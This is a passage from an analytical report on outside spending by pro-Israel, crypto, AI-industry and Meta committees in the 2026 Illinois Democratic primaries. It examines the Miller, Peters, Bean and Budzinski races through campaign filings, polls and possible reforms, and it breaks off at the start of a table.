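It made its first purchases on 6 February, the day after early voting began. By 11 March it had spent about $3.6 million on ad placements, in installments that grew from $300,000 to $900,000, and several hundred thousand dollars more on digital ads. It also spent about $300,000 on mail and $100,000 on phone calls. Simple News Channel described substantial airtime in the Chicago market and mail that highlighted Miller's record. At her election-night party, young cheerleaders wore "Go Donna Go!" shirts, repeating a refrain the ads had made famous in the district.

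Miller's own fundraising relied on some of the same people. Sheridan and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the $2 million she had raised by late February came from recent donors to AIPAC or its affiliates. Elsewhere in the article, they put her fundraising at nearly $1 million, which can't be her full total. She received at least $875,000 from AIPAC donors in the last three months of 2025 alone, and the Chicago Sun-Times reported that she led the field in fundraising, which would put her above Peters' $1.1 million.

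Jan Schakowsky, the retiring congresswoman from the 9th District, withdrew her endorsement of Miller in February because of AIPAC's support for Miller, according to The Intercept's *Illinois Results* (2026). Peters' campaign also linked some of Miller's contributions to Trump donors. Miller replied that she had no "MAGA donors" and that people gave to her because of her record. Asked whether she supported unconditional military aid to Israel, she said that Israel had a right to exist, which left her position on the aid unclear.

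### How Miller won

Miller received just over 40 percent of the vote and Jackson 29 percent. Peters came third with 12 percent, according to The 21st Show, an Illinois public radio program. The Associated Press called the race at 8:16 on election night. Miller's 11-point lead was the largest in the four open House primaries around Chicago. The district is so heavily Democratic that winning the primary almost guaranteed her the seat.

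Weigel wrote that pro-Israel and pro-AI PACs helped Melissa Bean to victory in the 8th District "and pushed" Miller past Jackson, which could suggest that both groups backed Miller. In the 2nd District they were on opposite sides, with pro-AI PACs backing Jackson and pro-Israel PACs backing Miller. The Intercept described the result more accurately in the heading "AIPAC Beats AI PAC".

Affordable Chicago Now's money almost certainly helped Miller. She was less well known than Jackson, so voters could learn new things about her from television ads. She was also the only candidate already running television ads in January. Her campaign manager, Delmarie Cobb, credited a positive tone and a focus on older Black women, who she said vote "in record numbers". Cobb had an interest in crediting the campaign, and a candidate can more easily stay positive when she has much more money behind her than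 anyone else.

Jackson's past is the other obvious explanation for his loss, since Think Big's ads could remind voters of his strengths but not make them forget why he had left Congress. Politico concluded that he had failed to turn his conviction into a story of redemption. That fit the December poll, which showed him starting with almost as many people against him as for him. He finished well behind even though his opponents had mostly stopped attacking him after his father's death and the memorial services had brought him extensive free publicity.

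### Two AI networks, one candidate

Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the antagonism between the two AI networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The comparison fits the people and money around each network, though OpenAI itself gave nothing and Anthropic barred the use of its gift in elections.

In the 2nd District, one of the two networks spent money to elect Jackson, and the other briefly planned to oppose him. Neither spent anything on Miller. Jobs and Democracy PAC had wanted Jackson to lose but did not spend against him, because AIPAC's allies and his own history were enough to defeat him.

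The network that favors tighter rules also did nothing for Peters, who had the strongest record on AI regulation of any candidate in the race and was under attack from Fairshake. Brown wrote that both AI PACs opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation, but in this race neither PAC spent against Peters or helped him.

Jackson was the only one of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future who had lost, according to a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted after New York's June primary. The loss may not have hurt the network's policy goals much, since the winner also wanted the United States to lead in AI and preferred that the federal government set the rules.

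## The "corporate pawn" attack on Robert Peters

Fairshake spent about $817,000 telling voters in the 2nd District that State Senator Robert Peters was a "corporate pawn." Peters had co-sponsored the state's crypto law, but Fairshake attacked him over his donors, not the law. He finished third with 12 percent of the vote, the only one of Fairshake's three Illinois targets to lose, though he would probably have lost without the attacks.

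### A Sanders ally who voted for crypto rules

Peters holds Barack Obama's former South Side seat in the state Senate. He was a community organizer before entering the legislature and a majority whip by 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois' 2nd Congressional District election, 2026 (March 17 Democratic primary)* (2026). Weigel reported in Semafor's *Illinois primaries showcase the rise of the bizarro-world super PAC* that Peters had campaigned for Bernie Sanders twice and joined the Democratic Socialists of America. Sanders and Elizabeth Warren endorsed him for Congress.

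He also co-chaired the state's task force on generative AI, which the Chicago Sun-Times described as a bipartisan effort to explore the technology's risks and opportunities. Peters said in an interview after the vote that these industries went after him because he had a record of holding them accountable (Illinois Public Media, *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*). The crypto vote alone is enough to explain Fairshake's interest.

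Peters's two main rivals worried the crypto industry much less. Stand With Crypto, an industry group that grades politicians, had given both Jesse Jackson Jr. and Donna Miller an A for promising to pass crypto-friendly legislation, according to The Intercept's *Crypto Spends Big in Illinois House Races* (2026). Fairshake could therefore attack Peters without caring which of the two benefited.

### Four mailings and a television ad

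Fairshake paid for four mailings against Peters, at $41,027.28 each. Its FEC filing of 25 February lists Kinetic Campaigns, a Virginia company, as the payee, and the running total shows that Fairshake had paid for two mailings by then. The next day Fairshake reported spending $639,107 on television airtime and $13,850 on production. It reported the last mailing on 11 March. Television accounted for four-fifths of the money, all of it committed in the last three weeks of the campaign.

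Several accounts put the campaign at $1 million, which was Fairshake's plan in mid-February. The filings come to $817,066.

Fairshake's mailers called Peters a "corporate pawn" who was "bankrolled by special interests", citing "nearly $140,000" in "corporate money" and a donation from a "hedge fund executive". Bill Scher's *Crypto and AIPAC Are Corrupting Democratic Primaries* (Washington Monthly, 2026) reported that Fairshake's television ad instead accused Peters of "smearing progressives" but did not explain how. The ad also claimed that "a dark money super PAC" was "flooding money into the race for Peters".

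Peters told Semafor that the attack was "kind of insulting — not just to me, but to the voters". He also said that Trump's top donors had paid for the mailer because they wanted a "lapdog" in the seat.

### Did Peters take corporate money?

Peters did accept the donations that Fairshake cited, according to Semafor. But he told Illinois Public Media that he "took no corporate money" and that grassroots donors had funded him entirely.

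Both statements can be true if they refer to different campaigns. Federal law bars corporations from giving to candidates for Congress, but Illinois lets them give to candidates for state office. The $140,000 therefore most likely went to Peters' state Senate campaigns. For the congressional race, he made a narrower promise to reject corporate PAC money when he joined a reform campaign run by the advocacy group End Citizens United (2026). A voter who heard "no corporate money" could easily have wrongly thought it applied to his whole career.

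The claim about grassroots donors is inconsistent with Peters's fundraising total. He said his campaign had received 30,000 contributions averaging less than $21, which comes to at most $630,000, but by 25 February he had raised $1.13 million. At least $500,000 must have come from larger, legal contributions rather than from people giving $15 or $20.

The bigger problem with Fairshake's charge is that a list of donations can't show that Peters did what corporate donors wanted. Marta Popadiak of People's Action Power, a progressive group that supported him, told The American Prospect that he had raised the minimum wage and ended the state sales tax on groceries. She was not a neutral source, but the vote that brought Fairshake into the race also went against an industry's wishes. The super PAC spent almost six times as much attacking Peters as he had taken in the corporate money it complained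 about.

Outside groups were helping Peters, as the television ad claimed. By the time Fairshake bought its airtime, Progressive Promise had spent $210,000 supporting him, and the union National Nurses United had spent $100,000. Later spending by the Working Families Party and People's Action Power brought the total to $452,500. But that was about 6 percent of the outside money in the race, and Fairshake alone spent nearly twice as much opposing him.

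### Borrowed progressive language

Weigel calls groups that advertise this way "bizarro-world" super PACs, after the comic-book world where everything is reversed. An industry that wants to stop a progressive who might regulate it runs ads telling progressive voters that the candidate is controlled by big business. The ads don't mention the industry's own business.

He traces the method to a 2021 House race in Ohio, where pro-Israel money helped defeat Nina Turner, a former leader of Sanders' presidential campaign. He says the ads portrayed Turner as disloyal to Joe Biden, who was then popular with Democrats, and as an opponent of Medicare for All, rather than as anti-Israel. Turner supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan, and the claim that she opposed it was based on her vote against the Democratic platform.

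Democratic Majority for Israel was the main group behind the campaign. Weigel, speaking live on the radio, attributed it to AIPAC, a separate organization that set up its own super PAC only at the end of that year. He was wrong about who started the practice, but his description of how it worked still holds.

AIPAC-linked groups then used this tactic widely. In the 9th District, Chicago Progressive Partnership attacked the left-wing candidate Kat Abughazaleh as a conservative, using two articles she had written in high school. The same group ran an ad praising another left-wing candidate, Bushra Amiwala, apparently to split the progressive vote. Amiwala demanded that the group take it down.

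AI money has paid for a similar attack in New York, where Think Big targeted Alex Bores for having once worked for Palantir, claiming that "ICE is powered by Bores's tech". The ad did not mention that Bores says he resigned over the company's work with ICE.

Both parties have this problem. In June, Axios' *GOP sparks fury with apparent meddling in Democratic primaries* (2026) reported complaints that Republicans were secretly helping far-left candidates. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told the outlet that both parties spend money this way.

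### Why not just talk about crypto?

As in the Senate race, an ad about crypto might have helped the candidate it attacked. If Fairshake had told voters that the industry's scorecard gave Peters' rivals an A, many Democrats would have taken that as a warning against them. According to Weigel, these groups' strategists look for whatever will work with primary voters.

The attack on Peters' honesty also targeted his main strength. Voters who liked Sanders' politics would have been more bothered to hear that corporations controlled Peters than that he was too left-wing. Few of them knew him well, so the mailer may have been the first thing some of them learned about him.

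The method works less well against a candidate voters already know. Fairshake and other groups tried to link Juliana Stratton to ICE, but Weigel said her campaign found that the attack backfired in areas outside Chicago where she couldn't afford ads of her own. It made her better known, and voters didn't believe that Governor Pritzker's deputy was secretly pro-ICE. That finding deserves some caution because it comes from the winning campaign. But one caller to the same radio program described getting at least five near-identical mailers about Stratton and ICE, and becoming suspicious because there were so many.

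Critics of the practice disagree about what it means for progressives. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee told The American Prospect that the ads prove voters are "hungry for challenging billionaires". Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a critic of the crypto industry, told The Intercept that cynical use of anti-corruption language makes it harder for real anti-corruption politics to succeed. Hauser's view seems better founded, because a super PAC that knows the message is popular can keep buying ads that use it, and voters who hear every candidate called corrupt have less reason to listen when the charge is true.

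### Did the ads stop Peters from growing?

Peters believes Fairshake had seen polls in which his support rose once voters heard his message, and that it spent the money to stop this from happening. Fairshake has not released any such polls. The two public ones, taken before the ads, had him in single digits:

| Poll or result | Peters | Miller | Jackson | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester & Associates, July 2025 | 4% | 10% | 21% | 43% |
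| Global Strategy Group, December 2025 | 5% | 9% | 24% | 45% |
| Result, 17 March 2026 | 12.4% | 40.4% | 28.9% | – |

White wrote that Peters had been polling in third place, but both of these polls put him lower. He was fifth in December, though the margin of error was almost five points, so the order of the candidates below Jackson meant little.

Peters grew from about 5 percent in December, when nearly half the voters were undecided, to 12 percent. That is slightly better than the roughly 9 percent he would have received if the undecided voters had split in the same proportions as everyone else. Most of the late movement went to Miller.

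The ads may still have reduced Peters's share of the vote. No public poll covers the weeks between December and the first mailing, when he was raising money and collecting endorsements, and his support could have been growing toward 15 or 20 percent.

But Fairshake is very unlikely to have cost Peters the nomination. Even if the ads moved 14 points from Peters to Miller, which is more than his entire final share, giving those points back would leave the two of them tied at 26.4 percent, and Jackson would have won with 28.9. IPM Newsroom also questioned how much the money could have mattered when Peters finished so far behind.

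White counts the race among those where crypto money supported an outcome that was already likely. Peters' theory about private polls is one possible explanation for why Fairshake spent the money anyway. Another is that Fairshake wanted to show other state legislators what happens to someone who votes for crypto rules, in which case it hardly mattered whether Peters could have won.

### Did the money scare off his donors?

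Peters also claimed that the prospect of so much outside spending frightened people who would normally have supported him, so he couldn't raise enough money to respond. He said national progressive donors already tend to prefer college towns and upper-middle-class districts to working-class ones like his.

His fundraising did slow down, but the timing doesn't fit Fairshake very well as the cause. He raised $415,000 in the first six weeks of his campaign, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Peters Campaign for Congress Announces $415k Raised by Quarterly Deadline*, and about $716,000 over the next eight months, or roughly $90,000 a month. Fairshake's plan became public only in mid-February, less than two weeks before the end of the period these figures cover. Campaigns also often raise a lot at the start, from supporters who have been waiting for the launch.

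Some allies also backed Peters after they knew about the attack. On 26 February two environmental groups endorsed him and cited the campaign against him as a reason to support him (Food & Water Action, *Peters is the Climate Champion in this Race*, 2026). The Working Families Party spent $112,500 supporting him in March.

These sums are small compared with the spending he faced. Peters may well be right that some donors looked at the race and decided not to give, though such decisions leave no record. If so, AIPAC probably deterred more of them than Fairshake did. He said three sets of super PACs spent a total of $5 million to $7 million against him, which is accurate if it includes everything spent to promote Miller and Jackson. Fairshake spent only about an eighth of that.

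The records do show that Peters couldn't afford to match Fairshake's advertising. He had $188,510 in the bank on 25 February, and the next day Fairshake reported spending more than three times that amount on airtime.

### The case for the ads

Fairshake declined to comment to The Intercept and Semafor, so it has never publicly defended what it told voters about Peters, though its defenders can make a reasonable case.

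The spending was legal, and the Supreme Court treats it as protected speech. Fairshake also put its own name on its ads. In its ad against La Shawn Ford, a narrator says that Fairshake "is responsible for the content of this ad". Weigel contrasted this with the AIPAC-funded groups that hid their donors.

Peters' donations were also a fair subject, and his own campaign made the same kind of argument about Miller. Heartland Signal's *AIPAC-linked donors help fuel Illinois' Donna Miller's fundraising haul* (2026) reported that his campaign manager, Matthew Fisch, said right-wing forces had picked Miller as their "best investment in this race". Peters asked whether Miller's early silence on the Iran war was a payoff to the pro-Israel group that supported her. When the radio host pointed out that Democrats do this to one another, Peters answered that money shows where a politician will stand on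 the few questions where allies disagree, a standard that entitled voters to ask about his corporate donors too.

Peters linked Miller's donors to an issue they care about, whereas Fairshake did not connect Peters' donors to any vote he had cast. Fairshake also did not mention the vote that it cared about itself. Scher, who says he isn't shocked when interest groups try to influence elections, objects to that omission. He thinks any organized group should be free to speak but should be open about its agenda.

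### Disclosure, runoffs and pledges

Earlier disclosure is the reform most likely to survive in court. Weigel noted that the Supreme Court has left disclosure rules standing, and he was skeptical of plans for a constitutional amendment. Requiring super PACs to name their donors before the vote would have exposed the groups behind Miller. It would have had little effect on Fairshake, whose donors were already public. A rule would affect Fairshake only if it made sponsors state their industry in the ad.

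Scher favors runoffs or instant runoffs in primaries, so that nobody can win with a small plurality, and Peters wants a discussion of ranked-choice voting. Under either system, an attack that only scatters votes in a crowded field would achieve less. Only seven states require a majority to win a primary and hold a runoff if no candidate gets one.

Candidates could also act without any new law. Larry Cohen, a former union president who works on money in politics at the Democratic National Committee, promotes a "People's Pledge", in which candidates challenge one another to reject super PAC money in primaries. He told The American Prospect that candidates had done this in a handful of races. In August 2026 a Massachusetts House candidate tried it against Protect Progress, a Fairshake affiliate. *The Crypto Money in Our Primary Comes From Trump's Tech Allies* (Poulos, 2026) asked Representative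 Jake Auchincloss to sign the pledge and renounce $94,763.80 worth of mail that the group had sent on his behalf.

A candidate can't order a super PAC to stop, so a pledge needs a penalty. In the best-known version, from the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown agreed that whoever benefited from an outside ad would give half its cost to a charity of the other's choice. That works with two candidates, because an attack on one plainly helps the other. With ten candidates in the 2nd District, nobody could have said who owed the money for an attack on Peters. He would also have had to renounce the $452,500 that outside groups were spending to help him.

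## Support for Melissa Bean in the 8th District

Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who had gone into banking, won the 8th District nomination with 31.8 percent of the vote, about five points ahead of the progressive Junaid Ahmed. The American Prospect noted that hers was the only open House race in which AI, crypto and AIPAC-linked money backed the same candidate. Elect Chicago Women, one of the committees that hid their AIPAC funding until after the vote, spent $3.9 million on her, according to IPM Newsroom. Citation Needed lists $1,138,421 from Think Big and, on its page about the race, about $557,000 more from Protect Progress.

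The two tech committees provided about a quarter of the $6.62 million that outside groups spent supporting Bean. Elect Chicago Women alone spent more than twice as much as the two combined.

### Bean's fight over state banking laws

Bean won the seat from a longtime Republican incumbent in 2004 and held it for three terms. She sat on the House Financial Services Committee. Mother Jones (2010) reported that finance, insurance and real estate donors had given her $2.5 million over her career, and that the US Chamber of Commerce gave her more in 2008 than it gave any other House incumbent.

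Bean's biggest fight was over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. After the 2008 financial crisis, an early version of the House bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act let states pass consumer protection laws stricter than the federal ones. Bean proposed exempting national banks from those laws. Americans for Financial Reform (2009), a coalition of more than 200 consumer, labor and civil rights groups, warned House members that her amendment would take away powers the states already had.

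Bean got much of what she wanted. On 9 December 2009, after several hours' delay, House leaders agreed to give the federal regulator of national banks more power to override state consumer laws, American Banker reported. According to HuffPost's *Former Congresswoman Now Officially Working For Wall Street*, she had threatened to bring down the whole bill over the issue.

She voted for the final law, however, and said that "the era of no regulation is over" in a statement from the New Democrat Coalition (2010), a group of moderate House Democrats. Barney Frank, who chaired the Financial Services Committee and for whom the law is partly named, told HuffPost that preemption was the only part of the law he and Bean had disagreed on.

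In 2009, Elizabeth Warren was asking House members to support a new consumer protection agency. She wrote in a memoir that one congresswoman responded with that morning's talking points from a bankers' association, in order. Warren did not name the congresswoman, but a source close to Warren told HuffPost that it was Bean. A former Bean aide, who had not been at the meeting, said Bean would never simply repeat a lobbyist's arguments.

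Bean lost her seat in 2010 to Joe Walsh, a Tea Party Republican. She later chaired JPMorgan Chase's Midwest operations and worked at Mesirow Financial, a Chicago firm.

### Why three interests chose her

The 2009 preemption fight, in which Bean fought hard to spare one industry from tougher state laws, closely resembles the current one over AI. Leading the Future wants a national framework instead of stricter state rules, and crypto companies would gain if Congress overrode parts of the Illinois law. Neither group cited Bean's role in 2009, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that it influenced them.

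More recently, Stand With Crypto gave Bean an A, and her campaign site promised to "promote U.S.-based blockchain innovation", The American Prospect reported. There was less evidence of her views on AI. Her website called AI a "powerful tool", according to WBEZ, and she did not respond to the station's questions about Think Big's money.

AIPAC's allies backed Bean and reportedly counted two of her opponents, Ahmed and Yasmeen Bankole, among the six people they most wanted to keep out of Congress. Ahmed's campaign said AIPAC donors had also given Bean more than $400,000 directly by early February. Bean had support beyond these three interests as well. EMILYs List, which works to elect Democratic women who support abortion rights, endorsed her in *Melissa Bean*.

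### "Architect of Obamacare"

Elect Chicago Women began its television campaign for Bean on 4 February. Ahmed's campaign put the first week's cost at nearly $400,000, in a statement quoted in *Catching up with the congressionals (Updated)* (Miller, 2026). By 11 February the group had spent $1,222,687 on Bean and $1,217,520 on Laura Fine in the 9th District, according to the FEC filing it made two days later. It thus began by spending almost equally on its two candidates, as Think Big did with Bean and Jackson.

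The group's ads presented Bean as a progressive "architect of Obamacare", the 2010 health care law. Semafor called this incorrect, and Weigel noted that she had been famously reluctant to support the law. The Daily Herald's *Melissa Bean will vote in favor of health care reform proposal* reports that she announced her decision only the day before the House vote, after days of indecision and a large demonstration by both sides at her office. She said she had received the bill's language that Thursday and had been waiting for an official estimate of its cost.

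Bean's vote still mattered because the bill needed 216 votes and no Republican supported it. She also took some political risk, since she represented a swing district where Walsh was campaigning against the bill. She lost that November, though the vote was probably not the only reason. Her own ad, released a month before Elect Chicago Women arrived, was based on that vote: "I lost an election because I helped millions of Americans get health care". Miller (2026), in *Congressional TV ads begin to sprout (Updated)*, quotes a Chicago Tribune report that the ad would run for ten weeks on streaming services but not on broadcast television. The super PAC exaggerated her role by falsely presenting her as an author of the bill.

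Think Big's online ads are harder to check because Citation Needed has none from this race. A progressive opinion piece in The New Republic reported that the ads credited Bean with challenging Wall Street banks and championing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Warren had proposed.

The claim about the bureau has a little truth in it. Bean voted to create the agency, and the Obama White House reportedly considered her to run it, which appalled many people who had campaigned for it. Bill Daley, then a JPMorgan executive, said in 2009 that she did not have a "knee-jerk aversion" to the idea, despite the bank's efforts to persuade her. But she was not its champion, having spent months trying to protect national banks from stricter consumer laws. The ads gave almost the opposite impression of her main disagreement with other Democrats.

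### Ahmed and six other opponents

Ahmed, a technology entrepreneur from South Barrington, had lost badly to Raja Krishnamoorthi in the 2022 primary. He supported Medicare for All and had organized protests against the use of a county jail to hold immigrants for ICE. Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers, endorsed him.

The Chicago Sun-Times' *Crowded primary for Krishnamoorthi's suburban House seat underscores Democrats' generational divide* (2026) described the other six:

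- Kevin Morrison, a Cook County commissioner, ran as a progressive.
- Yasmeen Bankole, a Hanover Park trustee, had worked for both Krishnamoorthi and Durbin.
- Dan Tully, a former military lawyer, had left federal service in protest at Trump's policies.
- Ryan Vetticad, 24, had resigned from the Justice Department, where he worked on the investigation of the January 6 attack on the Capitol.
- Neil Khot, a technology businessman, offered "common-sense solutions".
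- Sanjyot Dunung, who ran an education company, wanted to "rebuild the middle politically".

Ahmed attacked Bean's record more than he attacked AI or crypto. His favorite line, that she was "Wall Street's favorite Democrat", goes back at least to a 2009 post on HuffPost about her preemption amendment. His campaign also brought up her votes for tax cuts, a Central American trade deal and legal protection for gun manufacturers.

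Ahmed published that case partly for outside groups to use. A page on the Junaid for Congress site set out what voters "need to see", in which media and in which weeks, with women over 50 as the first priority. It also had a separate message for groups "that can only communicate positive information". Posting such a page for super PACs to read is called redboxing. Ahmed also hoped for outside help, though he refused corporate PAC money and condemned AIPAC's "dark money".

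He got very little. The figures in this table are from Citation Needed, which has no totals for the other four Democrats:

| Candidate | Raised by campaign | Outside support | Outside opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean | $1.76 million | $6.62 million | $59,600 |
| Junaid Ahmed | $1.6 million | $109,000 | $664,000 |
| Dan Tully | $726,000 | $96,400 | – |
| Yasmeen Bankole | $559,000 | – | – |

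Ahmed nearly matched Bean's own fundraising, even though she had put about $300,000 into her campaign. Including outside support, Bean's side had $8.4 million and Ahmed's had $1.7 million, which fits The American Prospect's estimate that he was outspent five to one.

Much of the money against Ahmed probably came from Chicago Progressive Partnership. Olander and Sheridan reported in *More than $30M in outside spending shaped Illinois primaries* that a super PAC that its opponents linked to AIPAC had spent about $1.9 million against Ahmed and Kat Abughazaleh. They didn't name the super PAC, but Ahmed complained to Semafor about groups calling themselves "Chicago progressives". The Intercept's *Who’s Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) reported that Elect Chicago Women had given Chicago Progressive Partnership $1 million. It also identified two wealthy Chicagoans among the donors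 to the AIPAC-linked groups in Illinois: Michael Sacks, who runs an asset management firm, and Tony Davis, who co-founded a private equity firm.

### Was Bean already ahead?

Bean was probably a slight favorite before any super PAC entered the race. An August 2025 poll for her side put her at 10 percent, Ahmed at 8 and Morrison at 5, with 68 percent undecided and a margin of error of almost five points. Her campaign called her the "clear front-runner", a claim that the political writer Rich Miller (2025) found amusing in *Some bold polling claims*.

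Bean's support rose to 20 percent after the pollsters told voters each candidate's job and hometown, and to 31 percent after "simulated communication" from the five candidates expected to have substantial funding. The campaign did not disclose the content of those messages, which could easily have favored her. Still, 31 percent is close to the 31.8 percent she received in March.

If the test was fair, Bean could have reached about that level with an ordinary campaign, and the super PACs' millions made little difference. But the result would hold only if voters heard her message, and Elect Chicago Women paid for much of the advertising that carried it, while Bean's own first ad did not run on broadcast television.

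Later signs also favored her. Heartland Signal's *New and notable 2026 candidates in the Midwest* (2026) cited a November survey in which she was the likely frontrunner, and Jewish Insider called her the clear frontrunner based on her fundraising in the last three months of 2025. She entered the election year with $1 million in the bank, and Ahmed had more than $835,000. None of this shows that she would have won by five points without help, and a two-point poll lead means little when most respondents are undecided.

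### Did a divided progressive vote elect her?

Weigel and The New Republic both wrote that candidates to Bean's left had split the vote, and The American Prospect reported that progressives wondered how she would have done against a united opposition. More than two-thirds of voters chose other candidates, but Ahmed received only about 27 percent, and the other six shared about 41 percent.

In a contest between only Bean and Ahmed, Ahmed would have needed about 23 of those 41 points, or about 56 percent of the other candidates' voters. He could have reached that share, since Morrison called himself more forceful against Trump than Bean and Bankole wanted a new generation of leaders, so many of their supporters might have preferred Ahmed. Dunung's and Khot's voters seem more likely to have preferred Bean. But the results do not record second choices, and people who voted for a younger candidate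 with a local following did not necessarily support Medicare for All.

Ahmed didn't need all the other candidates to drop out, though. If one rival with 10 percent of the vote had dropped out, and that rival's voters had preferred Ahmed to Bean by three to one, Ahmed and Bean would have roughly tied. A deal between two or three progressives could have been enough for Ahmed to win.

Bean's supporters would have responded if Ahmed had been pulling ahead. Outside groups spent $664,000 against him, but by 12 March AIPAC-linked committees had spent more than $2.6 million attacking Daniel Biss and Abughazaleh in the 9th District, where they saw a greater threat. They could have spent as much against Ahmed.

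The 9th District result also suggests that the split mattered less in Bean's win than it might seem. Two strong critics of Israel's government divided the progressive vote in that 15-candidate race, yet Fine finished third. Biss had a local reputation as a mayor and had spent weeks telling voters who was paying for Fine's ads. Elect Chicago Women's spending caught Ahmed by surprise, according to Semafor, and he had less time and money to do the same. The split let Bean win with less than a third of the vote. Ahmed might have beaten her head to head, but the results fall well short of proving it.

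### What the winners said

Josh Vlasto of Think Big congratulated Bean on social media and said the group "looks forward to working with leaders who will prioritize innovation over doomerism", a dismissive term for the fear that AI will lead to catastrophe. Bean had won without saying much about AI, and voters saw ads about banks and health care, so Vlasto's statement is better evidence of what Think Big expects from her than of what the district wanted.

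Fairshake boasted about new pro-crypto members of Congress, and that label was fair by the industry's own scorecard, which gave both Bean and Donna Miller an A. AIPAC posted that being pro-Israel was "good policy and good politics". The American Prospect replied that the political success was narrow and seemed to have cost about $4 million.

Bean said she supported campaign finance reform and more transparency, but she criticized Democrats who pledged to refuse outside support. She told the radio station WCPT that the primary winner might face a well-funded Republican and that "we shouldn't tie our hands behind our back". When reporters asked on election night whether AIPAC had contributed to her win, she said people had chosen her for her record.

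Bean's argument about Republicans was weaker in the redrawn 8th District, which was no longer the swing seat she had lost in 2010. Her Republican opponent, Jennifer Davis, raised $938,000, about half as much as Bean. The super PACs had spent their millions helping Bean defeat other Democrats. Her argument applies better where the general election is close, and a pledge covering only primaries, like the one Larry Cohen promotes, would still let candidates accept super PAC help in those general elections.

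### Nikki Budzinski, a much safer bet

The crypto industry's other winning candidate, Representative Nikki Budzinski of the 13th District in central and southern Illinois, hardly needed its help. She beat Dylan Blaha 76 percent to 24 (40,497 votes to 12,783), according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois' 13th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 17 Democratic primary)*. Heartland Signal's *Nikki Budzinski holds off progressive challenger Dylan Blaha* (2026) reported that NBC News called the race less than an hour after the polls closed.

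Protect Progress spent either $41,930 or $83,860 supporting Bean. Citation Needed's page on the race showed the higher figure in June, and its Illinois page showed the lower one in July. The higher figure is exactly double the lower, so the tracker had probably counted a purchase twice and then corrected it. Protect Progress may also have made two purchases at the same price, since Fairshake paid the same amount for each of its mailings against Peters, but the later figure is safer to use.

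Either sum was much smaller than the $2.46 million that Budzinski raised. Blaha, who ran as a progressive, raised $104,000. He told IPM News that he could not accept a Democrat who "takes corporate money and AIPAC money and votes against the people" (*Budzinski, Wilson to face off in general election*, 2026). He expected to run again in two years.

Spending on Budzinski, who was about to win by 52 points, could help maintain a relationship with her but can't have been meant to change the result. Fairshake had spent $582,374 on her general election race in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Illinois’s 13th District House Race*, and crypto companies or their executives gave her $28,000 directly for 2026. She sits on the House Agriculture Committee, which oversees one of the two agencies competing to regulate digital assets. The American Prospect reported that Fairshake concentrated much of its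 2024 support on incumbents from that committee and Financial Services.

The donor gets a friendly hearing from someone who will almost certainly vote on its bills, and other members can see that the industry rewards its supporters. It also adds a win to its record, though the value of such a win is uncertain. The money could be useful even if it changed none of Budzinski's views, because a group that expects to lobby Congress for years has reason to reward members who already agree with it. Fairshake spent more than 200 times as much against Stratton, which probably left the industry with a senator who has a grievance against it.

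## Meta's spending in four state House races

Meta spent on Illinois House primaries and stayed out of the congressional ones. Its committee, Making Our Tomorrow, had a budget of $750,000 and supported four Democrats, of whom only Paul Kendrick won. American Future, a sports-betting committee with far more money, also supported the three who lost, including the incumbent Jaime Andrade.

Making Our Tomorrow works only in state and local elections, so it reports to the state and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rather than the FEC. Its spending is in addition to the nearly $17 million that crypto and AI committees spent on the congressional primaries.

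### What Meta had at stake in Springfield

Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) called busy statehouses technology companies' biggest problem, because the federal government looked unlikely to pass significant technology rules soon. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* lists three proposals that Illinois lawmakers were preparing to consider: a tax on social media platforms, a two-year moratorium on tax incentives for data centers, and limits on algorithms that interact with minors. AI safety bills were also before the legislature that spring.

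Governor JB Pritzker proposed his version of the tax on 18 February. Social media companies would pay a monthly fee based on how many active Illinois users they collect data from, with higher rates for larger companies. The fee would raise about $200 million a year for education, and companies could not pass the cost on to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026). Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it would probably have been one of the largest payers.

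The proposed pause in data center tax incentives would make it more expensive for Meta to build AI infrastructure in Illinois. The company says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI development and infrastructure.

On children's safety, Meta complains of a "patchwork" of laws and wants app stores to verify users' ages and get parents' approval for downloads. That would shift much of the work to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, whereas limits on algorithms would apply to Meta's own products. Meta also faced a large legal risk. In August 2026 it agreed to a multistate settlement of claims that it had built addictive features and exposed young users to harm. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Meta to Pay up to $17 Billion and Implement Sweeping Child-Safety Reforms*, Illinois will receive up to nearly $768 million, which is about a thousand times what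 Meta budgeted for the four House races.

Pritzker's announcement of the fee probably did not prompt the spending. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* shows that Meta gave the committee its $750,000 on 12 February, six days before the announcement. Meta may have heard about the fee in advance, but the previous September it had already announced a broader plan to spend on state elections.

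Four members of a 118-seat chamber could not have blocked any of these proposals alone. They might not have tried, since Rallies notes that several of the candidates had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centers. Meta's stated policy is to support state candidates who share its priorities, without expecting anything in return. In Illinois it seems to have supported candidates who only partly shared them, perhaps because it valued goodwill from new members more than their position on any one bill.

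### Where the $750,000 went

Meta gave the committee $750,000, more than the committee reported spending. Follow the Money IL lists 39 payments between 18 February and 9 March, totaling $561,032. Illinois Election Data, a site that lists state filings, shows another $13,799 reported on 31 March, two weeks after the vote. ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*, which uses IRS filings, lists $694,332 in total spending by the organization from January to March, including any overhead or work in other states. The Illinois total was therefore probably between $575,000 and $694,000. IPM Newsroom's figure of about $750,000 appears to be the budget.

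Rallies reports how the first $340,000 was divided among the four candidates. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) gives later figures for two of them, from 13 March. The results below are from the Chicago Board of Elections, as of 31 March.

| District | Candidate | Meta, early count | Meta, by 13 March | American Future, by 13 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
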